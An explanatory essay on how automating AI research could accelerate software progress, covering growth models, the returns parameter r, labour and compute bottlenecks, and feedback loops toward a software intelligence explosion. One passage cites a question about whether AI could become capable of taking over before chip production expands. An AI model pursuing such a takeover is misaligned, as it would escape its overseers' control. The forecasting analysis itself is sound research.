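# How automating AI research speeds up AI software progress, with and without feedback loops

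## What drives AI software progress, and what automation changes

AI software progress is improvement in AI systems that comes from better algorithms, data, training methods and tools built around a finished model, rather than from more computing power. Until recently, people did nearly all of the research that produces it. AI systems now do a growing share, so AI is both a product of the research and an input to it. How much this speeds up progress depends on several separate effects, and people who argue about the speed-up often have different effects in mind.

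### More compute and better software

AI developers can make progress by using more computing power ("compute"), which they get by spending more on chips or by waiting for hardware engineers to design better ones. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a study by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to show how large the gains can be. GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up version of GPT-2, but it could hold a conversation and write working code, while its predecessor produced mostly incoherent text.

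The other route is to improve the software, which includes the neural network's structure, the algorithm that trains it, methods for getting good data, and later adjustments such as fine-tuning. It also includes "scaffolding", the surrounding program that lets a model do things like use a web browser or work through a long task in steps.

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. OpenAI researchers found that training an image-recognition system to the same standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For language models, the research group Epoch AI put the doubling time at roughly 8 months over 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026),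 a paper by academics and staff of AI companies, uses a more recent figure of about 4.5 months.

Effective compute combines the two sources of progress by multiplying the compute used to train a model by the efficiency gain from better software. A company that trains its next model with four times the compute, using methods three times as efficient, raises its effective compute twelvefold.

These efficiency figures don't capture every improvement. OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying GPT-3.5 to converse helpfully and giving it a simple interface, and nobody has a good way to express that as a saving in compute. Hardware and software progress are also harder to separate than multiplying them implies. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute. Some of the past progress credited to software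 may therefore have depended on growing numbers of chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make past data too optimistic a guide to progress if the number of chips stopped growing.

### Who does the research, and with what

Software progress has two main inputs. One is research labour, the thinking and engineering done by people or AI systems. The other is experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes each input as limiting the other, because researchers need compute to tell their good ideas from their bad ones, and the chips have nothing worthwhile to run unless researchers come up with experiments.

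*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides research labour by the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get compute. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs and build the simulated environments in which models train. The paper reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, when AI helped most with engineering. One participant from a leading company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made by himself.

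By the end of 2026, AI systems were doing some of the scientists' half of the work. The *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI research body, describes agents (AI systems that do multi-step work on their own) that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose ideas and test them. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

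Figures from Anthropic, collected by Chan and colleagues, also suggest that AI can write most of a company's code without doing most of its research. AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August.

AI agents seem even weaker at open-ended discovery. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test was an early version and covered only one technique, so the exact figure is weak evidence. But the result suggests that agents struggle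 with the same part of the job that the institute says people have kept.

### Full automation

AI research is fully automated when AI systems can do all the research and engineering work of a leading AI company. Forethought calls such systems ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") and defines them as able to replace any remote research worker at such a company. Because this definition covers only remote work, a person might still have to install the servers.

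The term "recursive self-improvement" is used less consistently. The AI Security Institute applies it to full automation, with no human intervention needed. The newsletter writer Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, says the world is already in its early-to-middle stages. People who agree on all the facts about what AI systems do can therefore still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

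Full automation matters so much because of the size of the workforce it would create. Chan and colleagues estimate that size from the computing power of OpenAI alone, which is enough to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which they count as a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives about 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million with the paper's margin of a factor of ten either way. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems, and that all of the capacity would go to research and none to customers. But even a tenth of the lowest figure would be 200,000 researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands.

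### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Suppose smiths in a workshop use their own hammers to make new ones, and test each new design at a forge.

If automation suddenly increased AI research labour tenfold, software would start improving faster right away. The estimate of 20 million researchers describes this kind of one-off increase. But if good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, progress will slow, as it would have with fewer researchers, and its pace will eventually depend again on how fast research labour is growing.

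Full automation would also make the research workforce grow faster. The number of human researchers can grow only as quickly as people can be trained, but a company that doubles its chips could run twice as many AI researchers, or more capable ones. Because compute grows much faster than the human workforce, software progress would speed up, and the higher pace would last as long as compute kept growing that quickly. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator*, which estimates the gain when no self-sustaining acceleration occurs, includes this faster workforce growth as one of two drivers. It assumes that compute keeps growing at a constant exponential rate.

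The feedback loop arises because smiths use the hammers they design. A better hammer makes every smith more productive, so the next improvement comes sooner. Suppose the crew stays the same size, each new design doubles what a smith can do, and each design takes three times as much work to find as the one before. Each wait is then one and a half times as long as the last, whereas without the loop it would be three times as long. The loop speeds up progress, but not enough to stop it from slowing. If the owner also keeps adding smiths, the loop still makes each new smith more productive.

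If each design instead takes only one and a half times as much work as the one before, and everything else stays the same, each wait is three quarters as long as the last. Progress then accelerates even though the number of smiths hasn't changed. The equivalent in AI is a software intelligence explosion, in which the software feedback loop alone accelerates progress while computing power stays fixed. The acceleration would eventually stop, because software cannot become infinitely efficient. Economists express the balance between rising difficulty and rising productivity as the returns to research effort, r, and progress accelerates when r is above 1.

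The idea of a feedback loop goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, he argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design even better machines. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, in a passage quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). Good's reasoning establishes that there is a loop, but that loop could either fade or accelerate. To conclude that an explosion is certain, he would also need a premise about how quickly the problems get harder.

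The feedback loop also depends on every stage working. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits it into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The second stage can fail if experiments are the bottleneck, and the third can fail if new ideas run out. Chan and colleagues add two obstacles. Some tasks may resist automation, and some steps take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more. However, they also point out that at the current pace of efficiency gains, an automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

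### Why ten times the labour is not ten times the progress

A labour speed-up is how many times more research labour gets done with AI help than without it, while a progress speed-up is how many times faster AI improves. The labour speed-up is nearly always larger. Reports of enormous productivity gains tend to be about the time saved on particular tasks, which is narrower than either measure.

A machine learning researcher at the July 2025 workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. If AI does half of a researcher's work ten times faster and the other half no faster, a week's work still takes 55% of a week, a labour speed-up of about 1.8. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up some parts of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts take up more of the total time. Full automation would remove this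 particular limit, because no part of the work would have to wait for a person.

Automating AI research would still leave experiments limited by compute. Ten times as many researchers with the same compute cannot run ten times as many experiments, although they can choose more carefully which ones to run. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, ten times the labour gives 10 to the power 0.55, or about 3.5 times the pace. Reaching ten times the pace through labour alone would take about 66 times as much labour. The exponents are modelling choices, and it is disputed whether a formula of this shape holds for very large increases in labour. If labour is a poor enough substitute for experiments, adding researchers can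 speed up progress only up to a limit.

Software is also only part of overall progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* equates three years of overall AI progress with six years of software progress, which implies that software accounts for half of the total. If software progress then becomes 3.5 times faster while hardware progress continues at the same pace, overall AI progress becomes about 2.3 times faster. Doubling the pace of overall progress through software alone requires tripling the pace of software progress, which takes about seven times the research labour if experiment compute stays fixed. Linch makes the same point without the formula, arguing that because AI assistance speeds up only the research work, a doubling of overall progress implies that the research work has sped up by far more than double.

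And 3.5 is a starting pace. What happens to it afterwards depends on the growth of the workforce and on the feedback loop.

### Where experts disagree

Participants with strong views at the 2025 workshop fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues found that the camps kept talking past each other because they had different ideas about how automation proceeds. The workshop report describes four of these ideas.

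In the "explosion" picture (the accelerating loop), AI takes over an ever larger fraction of the research, and the productivity boost climbs from perhaps 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold and beyond. In the "fizzle" picture (the fading loop), automation rises in the same way, but the research yields too little for the gains to compound. In the other pictures, full automation may never arrive. In one, which the report names after Amdahl's law, AI cannot do some activities, and these hold back the rest. In the "expanding pie", people keep discovering that further progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress there may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

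The workshop found that data may not settle the disagreement, because each camp can explain the other's evidence in its own terms. When models of the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could see a limit to their general intelligence, while an optimist could see clumsy software tools that somebody would soon fix. When AI automates another batch of research tasks, the optimist expects this to speed up automation of the next batch. The sceptic replies that the tasks easiest to specify and check are automated first, so quick progress through them only brings forward the point where progress stalls.

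After the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, Davidson moved strongly towards expecting full automation soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to accelerate once it arrives. A doubling without an obvious shortage of experiment compute is evidence against the view that such shortages slow progress immediately, but they could still slow it later, when labour has outgrown compute by much more. A company could thus be close to the jump in research labour but still far from the accelerating loop. The question is which of the four effects would withstand each of four obstacles: ideas getting harder to find, a shortage of experiment compute, slower growth in the supply of chips, and remaining work that only people can do.

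## The speed-up without a self-sustaining feedback loop

If r is below 1, better AI cannot keep accelerating software progress on a fixed stock of chips. Automating AI research could still make software improve several times faster, and the faster pace would last as long as computing power kept growing at today's rate. Forethought credits this point to Ryan Greenblatt. In an earlier post, Greenblatt and Mallen asked whether AI could become capable of taking over before AI labour had greatly expanded chip production. They listed a software intelligence explosion as one way this could happen, and a large one-time acceleration of software progress, without an explosive loop, as another. Evidence that r is below 1 would therefore not rule out this outcome.

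Feedback loops that fall short of an explosion are also not unusual. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, where better chips power better tools for designing chips.

### The growth model

Much of the recent work on this question starts from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how to apply it to AI. Adding researchers speeds up discovery, but doubling their number usually less than doubles the output, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Ideas also get harder to find. For software, this becomes

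growth rate of software = constant × E^λ ÷ S^β

Here E is total research effort. S is the level of software, measured in research labour, so S doubles when the same chips can do twice as much research. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate more work. The exponent β is above 0, and is higher when the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster.

If effort stays constant, every gain in S lowers the growth rate of software. Software grows at a steady rate only if effort grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software. Software then grows R times as fast as effort, where R = λ/β is the returns to all research inputs together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates R by dividing the growth rate of software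 by the growth rate of effort. It assumes that software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which puts R at about 1. This method is exact only if software has been growing at a steady rate.

Effort combines research labour L and experiment compute C:

E = L^α × C^(1 − α)

The labour share, α, is the percentage by which effort rises when labour rises by 1%. Greenblatt guesses that researchers would work about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute. Since 10 to the power 0.4 is about 2.5, this gives compute a share of 0.4 and labour a share of 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating α from budgets instead, because a company that spends its money well will spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. So α could plausibly be between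 a third and 0.6. The formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce compute to some extent, which is disputed.

Before automation, then, software grows at the rate

R × [α·gL + (1 − α)·gC]

where gL is the growth rate of human research labour and gC is the growth rate of compute. These are continuous rates, so 0.4 a year means growing about 1.5-fold each year, and 1.4 a year means growing about fourfold.

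The r that determines whether progress accelerates by itself is α times R. It is smaller than R because better software provides more research labour but no more chips for experiments.

### After full automation

Once AI systems do all the research, the research workforce runs on chips. Ord writes its size as the compute devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency of the AI. Research labour then grows at h + gS, where h is the growth that comes from compute alone and gS is the growth rate of software. Putting this into the earlier formula gives

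gS = R × [α·(h + gS) + (1 − α)·gC]

Software growth now appears on both sides of the equation because of the feedback loop. Solving for it gives

gS = R × [α·h + (1 − α)·gC] ÷ (1 − r)

Compared with the formula for human researchers, this one has h in place of gL and also divides by 1 − r. The division accounts for the feedback loop. If an outside change makes software 1% better, AI does 1% more research labour, which eventually improves software by another r per cent, which supplies still more labour. The total gain, in per cent, is 1 + r + r² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − r). With r at 0.6, the loop multiplies growth by 2.5. With r at 1 or above, the sum has no limit and software never settles at a steady growth rate.

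An example with round, illustrative numbers shows how the two changes combine. Suppose α is 0.5 and r is 0.6, so R is 1.2. Human labour grows at 0.4 a year, while compute and the AI labour it supplies both grow at 1.4. Before automation, software grows at 1.2 × (0.2 + 0.7) = 1.08 a year, so it roughly triples each year. After automation, it grows at 1.2 × (0.7 + 0.7) ÷ 0.4 = 4.2 a year, which is 3.9 times as fast. Faster labour growth accounts for a factor of 1.6 and the fading loop for a factor of 2.5.

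The feedback loop is by far the less certain of the two factors. With everything else unchanged, the total speed-up is 2.2 if r is 0.3 and 16 if r is 0.9. Faster labour growth could contribute at most a factor of 2 in this example, even if the human workforce had not been growing at all.

The switch to AI labour could contribute much less than 1.6, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If staff triple each year and every new employee counts in full, the switch adds only about 4%. Greenblatt's figure for human labour growth is lower because he thinks the average quality of recruits has been falling and larger teams work less efficiently. He counts a threefold increase in staff as equivalent to the existing staff working 1.6 times faster. But if the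 extra AI labour also comes from running more copies in parallel, its growth should be discounted similarly.

The value of r is uncertain partly because researchers measure software progress by savings in training compute, while the feedback loop depends on how much research labour those savings provide. The example assumes that doubling training efficiency has the same effect as doubling labour. In the comments on Greenblatt and Mallen's post, Greenblatt first guessed that it was equivalent to 1.1 doublings of labour. Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated about two, based on small machine learning experiments that suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggested 2.5, and Greenblatt then revised the guess to about two. With 1.5 doublings, r in the example rises from 0.6 to 0.9. With two, it rises to 1.2, and the formula for a steady speed-up no longer applies.

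A 16-fold speed-up couldn't last long in any case. With r at 0.9, software in the example improves by about eleven orders of magnitude per year. In the same discussion, Davidson estimates that software can improve by only about ten orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits.

### How long the new pace takes to arrive

The formula gives the pace that software progress eventually reaches. How quickly it gets there depends on λ as well as r. The table continues the example for the case where λ is 1, AI labour starts at exactly the level human labour had reached, and companies use every software improvement immediately.

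| r | Speed-up after 1 year | After 2 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7x | 2.1x | 2.2x |
| 0.6 | 2.3x | 3.3x | 3.9x |
| 0.9 | 3.4x | 8.3x | 16x |

The choice of r matters much less in the first year than in the long run. After one year, the highest speed-up in the table is only twice the lowest, but the highest eventual speed-up is about seven times the lowest. Measurements taken soon after automation would therefore be a poor guide to whether the loop was weak or close to the threshold. If λ is 0.5 because researchers duplicate more of each other's work, each of these steps takes twice as long.

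Companies can't use improvements immediately, because they have to train and deploy a new model before it can do better research. Ord calls the time it takes to go around the loop once the "generation time", and shows that it is crucial to whether growth can accelerate towards infinity. It matters less when r is below 1. If the best available AI researcher is always three months behind the newest software, its abilities still grow at the same rate as the software, so a constant delay doesn't change the eventual pace. But growth takes longer to reach that pace, and the company has less research labour at any given moment. With software growing at a rate of 4.2 a year, a model three months out of date supplies only about a third as much research labour as the newest software would.

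### A sudden jump in research labour

So far, we have assumed that the amount of AI labour starts at the level human labour had reached. But a company that automated its research could suddenly have far more researchers than it ever employed. Chan and colleagues estimate about 20 million.

Suppose research labour grows tenfold overnight and then resumes its old growth rate, with no feedback loop. In the example with r at 0.6, software eventually ends up at 10^0.6, or about four, times the level on its old trend. The pace of progress more than triples at first, then falls to 1.4 times the old pace after a year and 1.1 times after two. Almost three quarters of the gain comes in the first year. Software eventually returns to its old rate of improvement but stays about 1.3 years ahead of its old trend.

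The 1.3 years depend on the labour share and on how fast the inputs were growing before the jump, not on r. If ideas get harder to find more quickly, the extra researchers achieve less, but an ordinary year of research also produces less progress.

The feedback loop increases the jump's effect because the better software adds to the labour that produced it. With the loop, the same tenfold jump improves software about 32-fold, which is 3.2 years of progress at the old pace. This gain is in addition to the faster growth that the formula gives for an automated company.

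Whether progress speeds up or slows down after automation depends on the size of the jump. In the example, a jump of about fifteenfold would immediately bring software progress to its lasting pace, 3.9 times the old one. The pace would rise to that level after a smaller jump and fall to it after a larger one. A hundredfold jump would make progress ten times faster at first, but only 4.6 times faster a year later. Software would still be improving several times faster than before automation, though someone who saw progress slowing down might conclude that automation had disappointed.

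In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland offer a thought experiment in favour of trusting the formula for jumps of this size. They imagine an AI company with the same total compute as today's but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that people who expect this company to make much less algorithmic progress should also expect a company with an army of fast automated researchers to make much more. The formula has the same symmetry, since a tenth of the labour cuts the pace to about a third and ten times the labour roughly triples it.

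But losing researchers could hurt a company more than gaining them would help. It may already have enough people to run all the good experiments its chips allow, but with too few it would leave some of them undone. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the related objection that more researchers help only to the extent that a company can divide its research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. The standard models assume that each doubling of the workforce gives the same proportional boost, no matter how large the workforce already is. The article argues that this is implausible, although it still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion.

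The objection becomes more serious as the jump gets larger. For a thousandfold jump, the formula predicts that progress will be 32 times faster at first and that there will be almost four extra years of progress, even without the loop. No company has ever added researchers on that scale.

The jump at full automation could also be smaller than a comparison with human researchers suggests. Weaker AI systems will have been speeding up the work for some time, so they will already have found many of the easier improvements.

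### Forethought's calculator

Forethought's speed-up calculator estimates the lasting effect of faster labour growth and the fading loop, but excludes the sudden jump. Users enter the growth rates of human researchers and compute, the labour share α, the returns r, and γ, which measures how much training with more compute raises an AI researcher's productivity. With Davidson's quick best guesses for these inputs, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress, overall progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. The worked example above gives the same software speed-up if r is about 0.53.

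The calculator may understate how fast AI labour grows. Forethought describes the number of AI researchers as proportional to compute, and the productivity of each researcher as proportional to training compute raised to the power γ. If both increase together, total labour should grow at (1 + γ) times the growth rate of compute. Yet the page gives the new rate of labour growth as γ × gC, which leaves out the growing number of researchers unless γ is meant to cover that too. Cunningham and colleagues keep the two separate in their model by multiplying the number of AI researchers by a term for their quality.

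The difference can be large. If γ is 1 in the worked example, the speed-up is 3.9 when counting only quality and 5.8 when counting both number and quality in full. The higher figure is probably too high, because a model trained with more compute is usually larger and needs more compute to run. A company with four times as many chips could run four times as many copies of its old model, but less than four times as many copies of a new and better one. The right figure for this example is probably between the two.

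### If compute grows more slowly

The calculator assumes that compute grows steadily. That assumption matters more once AI does the research, because growth in both labour and experiments then depends on chips.

If compute growth in the example halves, from 1.4 to 0.7 a year, software in an automated company grows at 2.1 a year, 1.9 times today's pace. But human researchers would also have slowed down with fewer new chips, and automated research is 3.2 times as fast as theirs would have been. So automation could speed up research a great deal while the public saw AI improve only moderately faster than before.

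If compute stops growing altogether, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly, and its growth rate falls toward zero. The loop still multiplies the lasting growth rate by 2.5, but without growth in compute that rate is zero. If λ is 1 and software is improving at 4.2 a year when compute stops growing, the rate falls to about 1.75 after one year and is back near the pre-automation pace after two.

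Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a similar conclusion about METR's time horizon, which measures AI abilities by how long the tasks an AI can complete would take a person. Their model rules out a software intelligence explosion and assumes that investment in compute also leads to better algorithms. Because compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute, so if compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon does too. They describe their experimental evidence for this as limited, so the result rests mainly on the model.

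Fixed compute could be even worse for software progress than the formula implies. Some algorithms bring large gains only when developers have enough training compute to use them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which, past a certain point, better algorithms don't make AI any more capable unless training compute also grows. However, they also suggest that the historical pattern may have arisen because researchers expected to have more chips and so looked for methods that work at large scale. Researchers might look for different methods if the supply of chips stopped growing.

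For a while, AI labour could grow faster than the supply of chips, because companies can move chips from other uses. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in which OpenAI said the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt guessed that OpenAI was using about a quarter of its compute to serve customers, half for experiments and a quarter for large training runs. After automation, he imagined a fifth going to AI workers, three fifths to experiments and a fifth to training, with almost none left for customers. On those figures, a company could use AI for all its research work and still run more experiments than before. But it can move the chips that serve customers to research only once, and after that its research compute grows no faster than its total compute.

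Compute growth could also speed up, because more useful AI brings in more money for chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes an economic loop of this kind, in which higher output funds further research. The software and economic loops could then be self-sustaining together, even if the software loop would fade on its own.

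### If the labour share is different

The labour share, α, affects both factors in the speed-up. With R kept at 1.2, a labour share of 0.3 gives a speed-up of 2.0, and a share of 0.7 gives 12.5. When the labour share is higher, replacing slow-growing human labour helps more, and better software contributes more to further research.

But R should not stay fixed when we change how much past software progress we attribute to labour. The past growth of software, labour and compute is roughly known, and labour has grown slowly, so the more of the software progress we attribute to labour, the higher its returns must be. Greenblatt argues in a comment under the post written with Mallen that the returns to labour must be relatively weak if hardware explains nearly all past software progress, and look quite good if labour explains nearly all of it.

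Suppose we recalculate the example so that software grew at 1.08 a year before automation, whatever the labour share α. A share of 0.3 then gives a speed-up of only 1.8, and a share of 0.6 gives about 9. Above about two thirds, r exceeds 1, so no steady speed-up exists. The plausible range for α, from a third to 0.6, therefore includes both modest speed-ups and ones close to an explosion. Better evidence about how much researchers depend on compute would narrow this range a great deal, even without better evidence on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

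### If people still do some of the work

The formula for full automation can be extended to cases where AI does only part of the research labour. This assumes that extra work on the automated tasks can partly make up for slower work on the rest, as the model assumes for labour and compute. If AI supplies half of the labour, measured by its contribution to research, the eventual speed-up in the example is 1.8. If it supplies nine tenths, the speed-up is 3.3, which is most of the gain from full automation.

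The result is very different if the tasks cannot substitute for one another. By Amdahl's law, if people must still do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research labour rises only tenfold. After that, it grows only as fast as the human workforce. As with the one-off tenfold jump without a loop, software moves about 1.3 years ahead and then grows at its old rate. The speed-up lasts only if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks.

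Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop already is while people still do part of the work. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, the loop would sustain acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research effort by about 15%. They compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. The models had improved by 16 points since February 2025, so this comes to about 9% per point.

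That is roughly 60% of the strength needed for the loop to sustain itself. If the loop stayed that strong, it would eventually multiply software growth by about 2.5, without full automation or an explosion. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it measures only staff productivity, while research effort also includes experiments. If AI had only doubled research effort over those 16 points, the loop would multiply growth by about 1.4. They also expect the effect of each extra point to be rising, so the latest points have probably helped more than the average point since early 2025.

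AI may also be much better at improving some parts of the software than others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where training a model requires two processes and AI can reduce the compute needed for only one of them. If each process initially uses half of the compute, even reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, low-level code that already gets 50% of a chip's possible performance can at most double that performance. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up while AI improves the parts it is good at, then stalls unless AI also learns to improve the others. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new network architectures.

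## When the feedback loop makes progress accelerate

The returns to research effort, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. If r is 1, the next doubling takes as much work as all the research so far. If r is 2, cumulative labour has to grow by 41% to double software, and if r is 0.5, it has to quadruple.

After full automation, each doubling of software also doubles the research workforce. As with the smiths' hammers, progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. The table assumes that software first doubles 30 days after full automation, that the number of chips stays fixed, and that researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

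| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | First doubling | Second | Third | Total gain after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4x | 30 days | 60 days | 120 days | 13x |
| 1 | 2x | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 4,600x |
| 2 | 1.4x | 30 days | 21 days | 15 days | infinite after 102 days |

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If researchers duplicate some of each other's work, doubling times change more gradually, but progress still accelerates only when r is greater than 1.

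The infinite gain in the last row comes from the formula, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it from a real system. People who use such formulas think only that progress could follow the curve a long way before something stops it.

Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. In a Forethought example where r is 0.7, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in 300 days. That may be similar to what the best AI systems now gain each year from software, chips and spending combined.

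### The case for a software explosion

In a March 2025 study for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that r could well be above 1 when AI takes over the research. We can estimate r before then because it depends on how much work each doubling takes, not on who does the work. They compared the growth of software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers and found that efficiency had probably grown faster. After allowing for improvements that efficiency figures miss, they put r at roughly 1 to 4.

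Eth and Davidson then lowered this range to about 0.5 to 2, because human researchers had more chips for experiments every year, whereas a software explosion by definition happens with a fixed number. The lower range covers every row of the table, from a loop that fades quickly to one that explodes within months. They still called an explosion "at least decently likely" if people didn't act to prevent it.

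Their argument also requires each doubling of cumulative research to keep producing a similar number of software doublings. Part of the evidence is an analogy with other technologies, such as solar panels, whose cost has fallen by a fairly steady percentage with each doubling of total production over several decades. But those savings may come partly from practice in manufacturing, which has no close equivalent in AI research. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that a different relationship between research and progress could overturn their conclusion.

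### Adding chips to the loop

AI could also design better chips and, with robots, build more of them. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how likely each of these loops is to make progress accelerate.

| Feedback loop | Estimate of r | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% |
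| Chip technology | comfortably above 1 | 65% |
| Chip production | well above 1 | 80% |
| Software and chip technology | sum of the two | 75% |
| All three | sum of the three | 90% |

For chip technology, they started from evidence that the computing power a dollar buys had recently doubled about five times for each doubling of research inputs. They assumed that human thinking made up 60% of those inputs, which gives an r of 3. They doubled this to 6 because better chips can run more AI researchers and train better ones. They then reduced it to about 4 because ideas get harder to find, and a little further because experts warn that today's chips are approaching physical limits.

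For chip production, r is about 1 even without better robots, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories. Any improvement to the robots raises r further. Scarce raw materials could lower it, although innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

The r values of joined loops add up because the supply of AI labour depends on software multiplied by chips. Suppose software and chip technology each have an r of 0.6. When cumulative research doubles, each improves 1.5-fold, so AI labour grows 2.3-fold. Progress therefore accelerates, which would not happen with either loop alone.

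The combined probabilities are lower than they would be for independent loops, because Davidson and colleagues expect the r values to be correlated. If extra intelligence turns out to help little with research, for example, every loop gets weaker. If the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one had an r above 1 would be about 83%, even before counting cases where two weaker loops add up to more than 1. Davidson and colleagues' probabilities are rough judgements, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

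An r above 1 also doesn't mean that acceleration will be sudden. The same note gives the example of the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. A loop that depends on new chip factories could likewise accelerate for years before its growth became dramatic. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on software, where a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately.

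### Loops through the whole economy

Davidson and colleagues' April 2026 model combines many more feedback loops. It treats AI software, chips and other technologies as a network of research sectors, in which progress in one helps the others. The economy in the model also produces ordinary goods and services, and higher output pays for more chips and research. AI does some share of the tasks in each sector, so the model doesn't require full automation.

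Cunningham and colleagues generalise the rule that r must exceed 1 for explosive growth. They use a grid of numbers, each giving the percentage by which yearly additions to one stock, such as software, rise when another stock, such as chips, grows by 1%. The grid's dominant eigenvalue summarises all these links in one number. For one particular mix of percentage increases in the stocks, the additions to every stock rise by the same multiple of that stock's increase, and the eigenvalue is this multiple. If it is above 1, the additions grow faster than the stocks, so growth accelerates. In the simple case where every loop feeds the same pool of AI labour, the calculation reduces to adding up r values.

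Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, calculated how much automation the condition requires. Automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth, and 8% is enough to double the economy's steady growth rate. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, because returns to chip research have diminished much more slowly.

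The 13% threshold applies to the whole economy, so AI companies could automate far more than 13% of their own work without the economy reaching it. The threshold also rests on the generous assumption that more work on automated tasks can always partly make up for slow work on the rest. Davidson and colleagues think that bottlenecks from human tasks are important, and that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to explode. Their simulation in which growth becomes infinite within six years assumes full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, and leaves out those bottlenecks.

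An r below 1 for software is less reassuring in the network model, because other loops could add enough feedback for progress to accelerate anyway. But those loops work through investment and factories, so they would usually take longer.

### A threshold for partly automated research

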